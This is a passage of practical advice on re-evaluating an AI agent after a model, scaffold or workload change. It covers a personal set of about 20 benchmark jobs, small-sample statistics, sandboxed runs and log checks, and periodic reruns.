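When the model changes, a user should repeat the whole measurement on her own work. She can keep a set of about 20 past jobs with known good results, give them to the new agent without helping it, and record whether each result is acceptable, how long the run took, and how long she spent reviewing and fixing the result. She should do this in a copy of the project, where the agent can't damage anything real, and check the logs for actions she didn't ask for.

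Twenty jobs are too few to measure a small improvement. Suppose the old agent passed 16 and the new one passes 18, having fixed three of the old failures and broken one job that used to work. If the two agents were equally good, at least three of the four changed results would still favour the new one 31% of the time. The newly broken job deserves more attention than the total, because the user has probably stopped checking jobs of that kind.

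A new scaffold calls for a somewhat different test. METR found no significant difference in Opus 4.5's time horizon between scaffolds, so a switch may hardly affect success on short, self-contained jobs. But it can greatly change how long the agent runs and when it stops to ask for permission. If the scaffold also handles the agent's memory, the person running the agent should ask it about decisions from earlier sessions, both before and after the switch.

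She also needs to repeat the test when the work changes, even if the agent doesn't, for example when she moves it from a project with thorough tests to one with hardly any. It helps to record the model version, scaffold, type of work and date beside each result. Products that update themselves can change the model or scaffold without her noticing, so it's worth rerunning a few of the 20 jobs every month or two even if she hasn't changed anything.
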